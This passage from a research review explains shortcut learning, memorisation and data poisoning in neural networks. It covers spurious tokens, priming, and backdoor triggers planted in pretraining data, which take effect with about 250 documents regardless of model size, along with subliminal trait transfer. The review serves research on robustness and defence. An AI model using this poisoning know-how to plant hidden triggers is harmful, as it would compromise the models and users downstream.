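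Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, come closer to testing reliability itself. They wanted to make public texts useless for fine-tuning, so they looked for words that would distract a model from the content. They ranked each word w for each class y by

score = log2( p(w, y)³ / (p(w) × p(y)) ) − 2 × log2(1 + F)

where p(w, y) is the probability of finding the word together with the class, p(w) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and F is how often the word occurs. The first term favours words that go with the class, and the second penalises common words, which removes most genuine sentiment words and leaves names such as "Nolan". For IMDB, they chose one word per class and inserted it about once per hundred words.

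An instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters labelled 94.7% of clean IMDB reviews correctly before further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original reviews raised this to 97.0%, while fine-tuning on the altered ones lowered it to 74.0%. The test reviews had no inserted words, so the model had become worse at judging the content as well as learning the shortcut.

To test whether the choice of inserted words mattered, Java and colleagues put random words in the same positions. On tasks that ask for a positive or negative judgement, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% after clean fine-tuning, 53.6% with random words and 45.9% with the selected ones. Inserting random words lowered the score, and inserting words that correlated with the label lowered it further. The selected words had also been rare in the original data, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of reliability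 from that of rarity. But after insertion they were common in the fine-tuning set, so rarity there is unlikely to explain the damage.

Even a perfectly reliable feature has a limited effect if many examples lack it. In a thesis experiment, Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image-processing part of CLIP on ten kinds of picture, each with its own added patch. The gap at rank 64 was 4.0 points when 75% of the pictures had patches and 87.8 points when all of them did. The patch predicted the class perfectly in both cases, but in the first the model still had to recognise the quarter of the pictures that had none.

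### When two features predict the label equally well

A model can prefer one feature over another even when both predict every training label, so reliability alone doesn't explain which feature it learns. A study from August 2026 tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one experiment, one class was Spanish code and the other was English prose, so the model could tell them apart either by language or by whether the text was code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, for which these two rules give opposite answers, the fine-tuned model classified by language.

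The study compared 37 features in this way. They included writing style, lying and flattery, as well as planted strings such as "walnut", the invented word "vornetic" and the random string "xq7#Kp2v". The features formed 663 usable pairs, and the author trained on each pair in both combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose.

The score for a pair is the average log-odds of the label that fits feature A rather than feature B, measured on the conflicting test passages. Suppose the model gives the label that fits the language a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose and 0.88 on English code. The log-odds are ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 and ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0, so language wins by about 2.9. The author then gave each feature a single strength s, chosen so that across all pairs

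score(A against B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in a similar way. If language is 3 points stronger than code and code is 2 points stronger than lying, language should beat lying by 5.

These strengths predicted new results well. The author left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted which feature of the missing pair would win. For fine-tuned models, 92.4% of the predictions were correct. The strongest features included some that affect a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, while the weakest included lying, harmful advice and flattery.

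One number per feature does not fully describe what a model will learn. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones relied on mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones relied on confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the training runs produced a model that used neither and gave almost every passage the same label.

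### Why planted strings do well in fine-tuning

The study also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations without changing the model. When a probe used the average over all tokens in a passage, a feature's strength closely followed how much the feature changed that average. This is expected of a linear method, which separates the two classes along the difference between their averages.

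In fine-tuned models, planted strings and other mechanical marks were much stronger than their effect on the average activations predicted. The author suspects that attention is the reason, but did not establish this. A string inserted once barely alters the average over a long passage, but fine-tuning can teach the model to look for it and carry the information to the position where it gives its answer. Activations at that position did match the marks' strengths in fine-tuned models better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

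When the prompt named the feature to use, for example by asking how many specific figures a passage contained, the fine-tuned model relied more on that feature in the large majority of cases. It relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because its reliance on them had little room to increase. The same instruction barely affected the averaging probe, so naming the feature changed which information the model used for its answer but hardly changed how it represented the passage.

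Contradicting the shortcut in the training data also helped, by making the shortcut less reliable. The author added a third combination, such as Spanish prose with the label for prose, and tested the model on the fourth. Nearly every pair moved towards the intended feature, and the model labelled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the unwanted feature was more than about 12.7 points stronger.

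AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. The greatest concern is the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them for the intended features, but the author read only a sample. If the passages differed in some way nobody noticed, the models could have learned that difference instead.

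### From labels to generated text

Mateos Salles and colleagues chose classification because it has a few fixed labels, and they leave open how injected tokens affect generated text. When a model generates text, a feature of the prompt may affect only some of the words in an answer.

The fine-tuned models in the feature-strength study gave their label as an ordinary next token. An earlier round of the study, with 21 features, also trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example to write cheerfully for one and gloomily for the other. In pairs of features with a clear winner, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the labels. A shortcut can therefore determine which of two styles a model writes in, but the model was trained to produce both.

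*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers spurious attributes that are less clear-cut than a single token, such as a tone or a political slant. It splits each example's gradient into a part that pushes the model towards the attribute and a part that contains everything else. LoRA's update is roughly proportional to the sum of these gradients over all examples, so an attribute that most examples share can build up even if no single example shows it strongly. The paper assumes this split rather than demonstrating it.

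Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, examined generated answers directly. They compared three methods of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. For each method they gave either 10% or 90% of the training examples a spurious pattern, and they tested three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights. These are average accuracies, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious examples:

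| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic, results only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a document, a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a document, always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in arithmetic, and SFT in questions about documents. But most of those differences are already present when 10% of the examples are spurious, and no run had 0%. SFT also had the largest drop in performance of all when the good answers said only "no answer", which changes the content of the answers rather than adding a small cue beside it.

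Adding extra words and dates to the answers hardly affected accuracy. This is compatible with the IMDB result, because there the date was injected into the text the model had to judge. The accuracy score would not have shown whether a model had learned to add a pointless date to every answer, because the answers could still have been correct. A direct test would put the feature in the prompt and compare what the model writes with and without it, as researchers do with triggers planted in pretraining data.

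## How few examples a rare pattern needs

In many of the fine-tuning experiments, a planted token appeared in at least half of one class's texts. Accidental patterns are usually much rarer. Their frequency can be measured as a count, the number of training examples that contain the pattern, or as a share, the fraction of the training set that contains it. If 100 documents contain an odd string and a developer adds a million ordinary documents, the share falls but the count stays at 100. A larger training set therefore protects a model from such accidents only if the pattern's effect depends on its share.

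### A letter in a single image

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers with a pattern that appeared in the smallest possible number of training examples, one. They had hospital X-rays in mind, where software that removes patients' names might miss one picture. They put a letter A, five pixels by five, in the corner of only one training image.

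Their measure assumes a tester who knows the letter but cannot see the training data. The tester takes clean pictures c from a different dataset and makes two copies of each, u with the letter and r with a patch of random pixels. The score is

M = average of KL(f(c) ‖ f(u)) − average of KL(f(c) ‖ f(r))

where f gives the network's class probabilities and KL is the KL divergence between two sets of them. If M is above zero, the letter changes the predictions more than a random patch does, and Hartley and Tsaftaris count this as memorisation.

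A second version of the study tested the effect more directly by comparing the letter with random patches on training images from the marked image's class. Hartley tried 100 marked images per dataset. For the five most affected images in each dataset, the letter raised the average probability of the class by 4 to 6 percentage points more than a random patch did. For some images the difference was negative, and the result for a given image varied with the random seed used in training.

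Standard precautions against overfitting did not reduce memorisation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, data augmentation trains on altered copies of the images, and batch normalisation rescales the network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average M was 0.018 without these methods, 0.13 with augmentation, 0.38 with dropout and 1.7 with batch normalisation. Augmentation may have increased memorisation because the network saw many versions of the marked image, all with the letter. Memorisation began early in training, so stopping early did not prevent it either.

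These averages leave out every image with a negative score. The comparison with random patches is also imperfect, because a network might react more to a letter than to noise even if it never saw that letter in training. Another experiment avoids this problem. Hartley estimated how strongly training on an image affects the network's prediction for that image, then added the letter and retrained with the same seed. For the least influential image in a set of handwritten digits, the estimate rose from almost zero to slightly above that of the most influential image. The network could already classify this image from what it had learned from the others, but adding the letter made it learn from this particular image. The test covered only two images.

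### From one marked image to a hundred

Yang and colleagues, who also worked with image classifiers, varied the number of training images containing a pattern from one to several thousand. They added a fixed pattern to randomly chosen images of one class and trained five networks for each setting. They then measured the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

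The clearest result came from strong random noise over the whole image, for which the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images on all three datasets and for both classes tested. Noise patterns generally scored higher than small marks in a corner, and Yang and colleagues suggest that dispersed patterns are easier to learn. But noise over the whole image also changes it more in total, so the higher scores could come from the size of the change rather than its spread. The networks learned a pattern even when it resembled the core feature of another class or when augmentation moved it around during training.

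It took more examples to cause many additional errors. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, however many training images were marked. When the researchers added the pattern to test images of the other classes, accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. One to three examples can therefore shift a network's probabilities without changing many of its classifications.

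Ten examples could also be enough for a natural pattern to affect a network's predictions. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as autumn, water or dim light. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of it, all showing the same kind of object. If the only autumn pictures show aeroplanes, for example, a network might label a bear in an autumn wood as an aeroplane. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs significantly increased errors of this kind.

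Weight decay and adding random noise to the input images both lowered the score with little loss of accuracy. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, lowered the score only when it also lowered accuracy. None of the three methods removed the association completely.

### A surprising word after three presentations

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, asked what a language model learns from one short text. They used 1,320 texts, each with one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "ramen". The contexts around the keywords ranged from true statements to scrambled words. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and associates joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

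Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

where P_before and P_after are the keyword's probabilities before and after training, and the average runs over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as the beginning of a sentence about the colour of sand. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score for that prompt is 100. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

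The keyword's probability in its own text predicted priming best out of eight simple measurements taken before training. Priming usually followed when the model gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. The pattern held in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which share the same test prompts, so differences in the keyword's starting probability on those prompts cannot explain it. How improbable the keyword is in context matters here, rather than how rare it is overall. A common word such as "teacher" can be very improbable at a particular point in a text.

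In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues included the text as one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They also tried presenting it only once every 20 batches, making it one in 160 training examples. The link between surprise and priming was clear after just three presentations.

The first of two remedies tested was to rewrite the text so that intermediate descriptions lead up to the surprising keyword, which makes the keyword more predictable. On the 48 texts with the strongest priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simple rewording and spelling out the text's logical consequences both helped less. This supports the view that surprise causes priming, although the rewriting also changed other things about the text.

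The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight updates. In PaLM 2 it reduced priming by a median of 96%, left memorisation of the text largely intact and did not harm the model's prediction of Wikipedia text. When the researchers kept only the largest 15% of updates, both memorisation and priming remained. The largest updates therefore seem to cause most of the spread to other contexts, while the model can learn the text without them.

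Sun and colleagues could not explain why surprise leads to priming. One possibility is that a surprising word's probability must rise more for the word to be learned, and that this also raises its probability in similar contexts. Memorisation and priming did increase together over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

### 250 documents in training sets of different sizes

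The experiments so far don't show whether a handful of examples would still matter among billions of tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger, a string planted to change the model's output when it appears later. In these documents, meaningless text followed the trigger, so a model that learned the association would write gibberish after it and otherwise behave normally.

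Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens each. The standard runs used about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Additional runs for the two smallest sizes used half or twice the usual data. Every run included 100, 250 or 500 trigger documents.

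They measured the association by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, no model learned the association. During training, models of different sizes learned the association after seeing similar numbers of trigger documents.

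Comparing model sizes does not by itself prove that the amount of clean data has no effect, because larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the greater dilution. The runs with half and twice the data address this by varying the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size. They gave similar results but cover only a fourfold range.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The model needed a similar number of trigger examples at all three sizes. According to a formula they fitted to the results, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises that number by only about five, though they caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

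Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to teach it the same switch to German. The share of trigger examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many trigger examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more of them in total when many fell in the same batch. They suspect that the number of update steps that include trigger examples also matters. The Adam optimiser could produce this effect, because extra trigger examples in a batch enlarge the gradient but hardly enlarge the step.

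The association faded slowly when Pythia continued training on clean text alone. In a fine-tuning experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, it almost disappeared after 100,000 further clean examples. Clean data could therefore weaken the association when added after the trigger examples, although it had little effect when mixed with them.

### Why a rare string may resist dilution

A rare token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token is present. If a model stored a rare trigger's planted association entirely in that embedding, gradients from a million texts without the trigger would not weaken it. A common word also occurs in many texts where the planted association is wrong, and training on those texts weakens the association.

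Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model that makes this more precise. For a small number of marked examples, their equations can be simplified to

effect of the pattern = r × qS / (qS + σ² + λ)

where q is the share of training examples with the pattern, S is the pattern's squared size and σ² is the ordinary variation of the data in the same direction. The term λ is the strength of weight decay, and r is the part of the marked examples' label that the core feature leaves unexplained.

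| Share of examples with the pattern | Effect if S is 500 times σ² | Effect if σ² is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.91r | r |
| 1 in 500 | 0.50r | r |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.09r | r |

Both columns assume no weight decay. Dilution weakens a pattern that competes with ordinary variation, but if nothing else in the data resembles the pattern, the fitted effect is the same at any share above zero. The formula also accounts for the two precautions that helped in the image experiments, since input noise increases σ² and weight decay increases λ.

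A string that occurs nowhere else in a training set resembles the case where σ² is zero, but this is a conjecture about language models. The formula describes a fully trained linear model, whereas a language model also needs enough update steps to learn the association, which may be why 100 documents were too few. Most of a language model's weights also process every text, so clean text can change them without changing the trigger's own embedding. The fading under clean training suggests that this happens. Souly and colleagues did not compare a rare trigger with an ordinary word in their pretraining runs, so those runs show that the count mattered for a distinctive trigger, but not that it mattered because the trigger was distinctive.

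### When clean data strengthen the association

Clean examples can even help a model learn the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name "Michael". Its 5,000 answers contained only numbers. Earlier research had found that such data can still pass on a model's traits to another copy of the same model, which is called subliminal learning.

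A copy trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

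In the original 5,000 examples, the name and the number-list format always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues propose that the model links German to the format, which is the stronger feature. An ordinary question does not have that format, so the model answers in English. The added lists have the format without the German, so only the name still predicts German. These extra examples strengthen the trigger by contradicting the competing explanation, whereas those in the feature-strength study weakened a shortcut by contradicting the shortcut itself.

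Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p is the number of trigger examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, which here is not a share, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the trigger examples, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and closely matched clean data (q = 1), 5,000 trigger examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. But 100 trigger examples give only 0.06 even with the same clean data, because the term c/n_p stays large.

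The experiments show the same minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 lists from the German-speaking model to learn the association. The other training data's resemblance to those lists also mattered, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. In tests with a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the association appeared when the optimiser was a version of Adam but never when it was plain SGD.

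The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them all 7. An image classifier trained on these and on correctly labelled higher digits classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

Dilution does weaken some associations. Clarke and colleagues found that very large amounts of clean data lowered the rate again once the average batch contained less than one trigger example. They also cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean data almost eliminated the effect. In their own language-model experiments, they fine-tuned two small models, so it is unclear whether contrast with clean text also helps a model learn a trigger during pretraining.

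### Where the share decides

The share of bad data matters more when the data have no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a matched model trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Perplexity measures average prediction quality, which a rare trigger would hardly affect because almost no ordinary text contains it.

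The share of the training data that contains a set of facts can also determine whether a model learns them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as their birth date and employer, in varied wording. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million weights could recall almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. For a larger model trained on more biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the data and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

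Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model that can store only part of its training data reduces its loss most by storing whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. If web text lowers it more than the biographies do, the biographies get almost no capacity, however long training lasts. Once the biographies' share of the training data passes a threshold, storing them lowers the loss more than storing additional web text would, and accuracy rises quickly.

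This may explain why a model can learn a trigger from 250 documents but fail to learn a birth date after seeing it thousands of times. The biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, and learning one does little to help the model learn another. The trigger documents all support a single rule, which takes up little capacity and improves the prediction of every token that follows the trigger. Neither group tested this comparison directly. However, Gu and colleagues found that models memorised more biographies in total when the training data included only a random subset of them. The overall share of biographies in the data stayed the same, so each one in the subset appeared more often.

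## Two mathematical accounts of how shortcuts lead to memorised examples

The experiments with a single marked image showed that a model can link a detail to the label of the one training example that contains it. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) calculates the strength of this link when the detail is pure noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model memorises the exceptions when it relies on a spurious feature that fits most of the data. Both accounts concern classifiers and simple regression models, and most of the experiments use images.

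### Recovering a label from noise

Bombari and Mondelli write each training input as z = [x, y]. The core feature x alone determines the label g, and y is noise specific to that example. In their image experiments, x is a picture and y is a frame of random pixels around it.

To find out whether a model has memorised the frame of training example 1, they put a fresh picture x′ inside that frame. This gives the query z′ = [x′, y1], and the measure of memorisation is

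Cov(f(z′), g1)

where f(z′) is the trained model's output and g1 is the label of example 1. The covariance is positive if the output tends to be high when g1 is high. Neither x′ nor y1 contains any information about g1, so a covariance above zero can only come from training on example 1.

The model in their derivation is

f(z) = φ(z) · θ

Here φ(z) is a list of features that a fixed rule computes from the input, θ is a list of trainable weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. There are more weights than training examples, so the model can fit every label exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

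Stability measures how much one training example changes the model. If f₋₁ is the model trained on everything except example 1, the stability with respect to that example is

S1(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z)

On example 1 itself, this quantity equals g1 − f₋₁(z1), the error the model would have made without training on that example. It resembles counterfactual memorisation, which also compares models trained with and without an example.

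Feature alignment determines how far this change carries over to other inputs. When example 1 joins the training set, the model still has to fit all the other examples, so the change in θ must be perpendicular to their feature lists. Let r be what remains of φ(z1) after removing everything that a weighted sum of the other examples' features can reproduce. The smallest change in θ that fits the new label is r × S1(z1) / (r · r). The output for any input z therefore changes by

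S1(z) = F(z, z1) × S1(z1), where F(z, z1) = (φ(z) · r) / (r · r)

The feature alignment F equals 1 when z is training example 1 itself, and 0 when z shares nothing with the part of that example that was new to the model.

For the query z′, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the alignment is close to a constant γ in two standard models, so that

f(z′) ≈ f₋₁(z′) + γ × (g1 − f₋₁(z1))

Suppose the label is 1, a model trained without the example would have predicted 0.4 for it, and γ is 0.25. Training on the example then raises the model's output for a different picture in the same frame by 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15.

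Only the last term depends on g1, which leads to the limit

Cov(f(z′), g1) ≤ γ × √R × √Var(g1)

where R is the mean squared error on new inputs of the model trained without example 1, and Var(g1) is the variance of the labels. If the labels are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, their variance is 1. With R = 0.16 and γ = 0.25, the covariance can be at most 0.1. A model that generalises well therefore memorises little noise, because it already predicts most labels from the core feature. The paper describes memorisation as proportional to the generalisation error, but the inequality gives only an upper limit.

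### What determines the alignment

One of the two models is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by treating its output as linear in small changes to its weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Bombari and Mondelli derive

γ = α × (μ1²α + μ2²α² + μ3²α³ + …) / (μ1² + μ2² + μ3² + …)

α is the share of the input's coordinates that are noise. Each neuron applies a non-linear function, called the activation function, to its input. The numbers μ1, μ2 and so on are the coefficients of this function's derivative when written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard series h0, h1, h2 and so on, of rising degree.

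If the derivative is h0 + h1, only μ1 counts and γ = α². If it is h0 + h7, then γ = α⁸.

| Share of the input that is noise (α) | γ with h0 + h1 | γ with h0 + h7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

With high-degree terms, two inputs have similar features only if they are nearly identical, so the frame alone barely activates what the model learned from the whole picture. The other model has a random first layer and trains only the second. For this model, they prove a lower limit on γ that depends on α and the activation function in a similar way. In both models, γ is above zero whenever part of the input is noise and the activation function is non-linear.

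The experiments support these predictions. Bombari and Mondelli trained tangent-kernel models to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and photographs of cats from ships, then tested them on the frames alone, with the remaining pixels set to zero. The models recovered labels from the frames more often than chance. As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on new pictures rose and accuracy on the frames fell. The h7 activation function reduced accuracy on the frames, as predicted. In ordinary networks, including convolutional ones, accuracy also rose on new pictures and fell on the frames as the training set grew, although the theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

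Bombari and Mondelli suggest that, in a language model, y could be a person's name and the information to recover could be the address that follows it. Under their formula, the effect would be very weak in a long passage. If a name makes up 1% of the input, γ is at most 0.0001 in the tangent-kernel model. But a language model, unlike a fixed set of features, can learn to direct its attention to the name, so a token's share of the text is probably a poor guide to its alignment. In the fine-tuning experiments, for example, a single date in a film review could determine the label.

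### A shortcut that leaves exceptions

In Bombari and Mondelli's account, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Bayat and colleagues add one that predicts the label for most examples. They use y for the label, which is −1 or +1, and in slightly simplified form each input is

x = (y, 5a, ε)

The first coordinate is the core feature. The spurious attribute a is also −1 or +1, and it matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The factor 5 makes a easier to learn. The last part, ε, is a list of random numbers that differs between examples. If the task is to tell cows from camels, the core feature is the animal, a is a background of grass or sand, and ε is the incidental detail of each picture.

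A linear classifier with weights u, v and w predicts the sign of

u × y + v × 5a + w · ε

Multiplying this score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The core feature adds u to every margin. The spurious feature adds 5v to the margins of majority examples and subtracts 5v from those of minority examples.

Training starts with all weights at zero. The gradient for the core weight u is proportional to 1, and the gradient for the spurious weight v is proportional to 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4. After one step, v is therefore four times u, and the spurious feature contributes 20 times as much to the score as the core feature, so the classifier gets the majority right and the minority wrong.

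Without ε, the classifier gets the minority examples right only if u exceeds 5v. If training continues for long enough, gradient descent on this kind of classifier approaches, up to an overall scale, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here that solution is u = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ends up using only the core feature.

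With ε, the classifier has another option. Take 100 training examples, 10 of them in the minority, and suppose that each example's noise has a squared length of 100 and is perpendicular to the noise of all the others. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise to w raises that example's margin without affecting any other. Raising a margin by δ in this way adds δ²/100 to the sum of squared weights. The best solution therefore minimises

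u² + v² + (90/100) × (1 − u − 5v)² + (10/100) × (1 − u + 5v)²

where the last two terms are the cost of using noise to raise the majority and minority margins to 1. The minimum is at u = 0.278 and 5v = 0.556.

| Example | Core feature | Spurious feature | Own noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, majority | 0.278 | 0.556 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Training, minority | 0.278 | −0.556 | 1.278 | 1 |
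| New, majority | 0.278 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.83 |
| New, minority | 0.278 | −0.556 | 0 | −0.28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and every new minority example wrong. It has memorised the minority training examples through their noise, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Once the memorised examples have margins as large as those of the other training examples, they no longer move the classifier towards the core feature.

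The number of minority examples matters as well as their share. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, and the same noise, the minimum moves to u = 0.784 and 5v = 0.172. New minority examples then have a margin of 0.61 and are classified correctly. This is because memorising a hundred exceptions takes more weight than relying on the core feature, whereas memorising ten takes less.

Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of the result, where the classifier fits the training data perfectly but labels almost every new example according to a. Besides a strong enough spurious feature, their theorem requires only that the number of noise coordinates far exceed the logarithm of the number of examples. That condition looks too weak, because a linear classifier cannot use noise to fit random exceptions that far outnumber the noise coordinates. The conclusion also requires many noise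 coordinates for each minority example.

### A shortcut learned first on fresh data

A shortcut can also dominate when a model cannot memorise exceptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small neural network trained on each example only once.

Each input is a list of d numbers, each −1 or +1. The label is −x1 × x2, the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number, x3, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and differs from it in the rest, which are the minority examples.

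At the start of training, x3 pushes each neuron directly in a useful direction, while the push towards the XOR pattern is smaller by a factor of about √d. The weights on x3 therefore grow first, and exponentially. The majority examples soon have large margins, and the gradient from an example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so little gradient remains for learning the XOR pattern.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy tends to 100% on majority examples and to 0% on minority examples as d grows. This holds even after the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if x3 were uninformative. The proof assumes that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d, and covers only a limited training time.

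If λ stays constant, the shortcut seems to delay the learning of the core feature rather than prevent it. The weights on x3 stop growing when the average margin m satisfies 1/(1 + e^(−m)) = 1 − λ, because the errors on the minority then balance the remaining pull from the majority. At λ = 0.1 this happens at m = 2.2. Both groups still push the network towards the XOR pattern. In an idealised version with one neuron, the core feature grows from then on at the rate

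2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 at λ = 0.1 and 0.014 at λ = 0.001, so learning is about 29 times slower when minority examples are a hundred times rarer. In simulations of the full network with a large enough λ, several neurons learned the XOR pattern after about 500 steps, while others kept responding to x3.

These results qualify the claim by Bayat and colleagues that spurious correlations become harmful when combined with memorisation. A model trained on fresh data can rely on a shortcut simply because training ends too soon. Memorisation can make this reliance permanent by removing the errors from which the model would eventually have learned the core feature.

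### Training on what the shortcut gets wrong

Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training (MAT), which is meant to make those errors continue to affect training. It uses held-out predictions, which a model makes on examples it did not see in training. A model that has memorised a minority example predicts its label correctly, but a model that relies on the same shortcut and has never seen the example gets it wrong.

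They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, with a procedure that encourages reliance on shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half. Next comes calibration, which adjusts these predictions to match how often they are right. The main model trains on the loss

−log softmax(f(x) + log q(x)), evaluated at the true label

where f(x) is the model's list of logits, one for each class, and q(x) is the list of calibrated held-out probabilities. If the auxiliary network already gives the true label a high probability, the loss is low from the start and the main model has little to gain from the example. If the auxiliary network gives it a low probability, the loss is high.

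In the toy model, an auxiliary classifier that relies on the background is right 90% of the time. After calibration, it gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for majority examples and 0.1 for minority examples. An example's pull on the weights is 1 minus the probability of its true label, so the first training step changes as follows:

| | Ordinary training | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of a majority example | 0.5 | 0.1 |
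| Pull of a minority example | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total push on the core weight | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Total push on the spurious weight | 5 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 2 | 5 × (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0 |

With MAT, the pushes of the two groups on the spurious weight cancel, and only the core weight grows.

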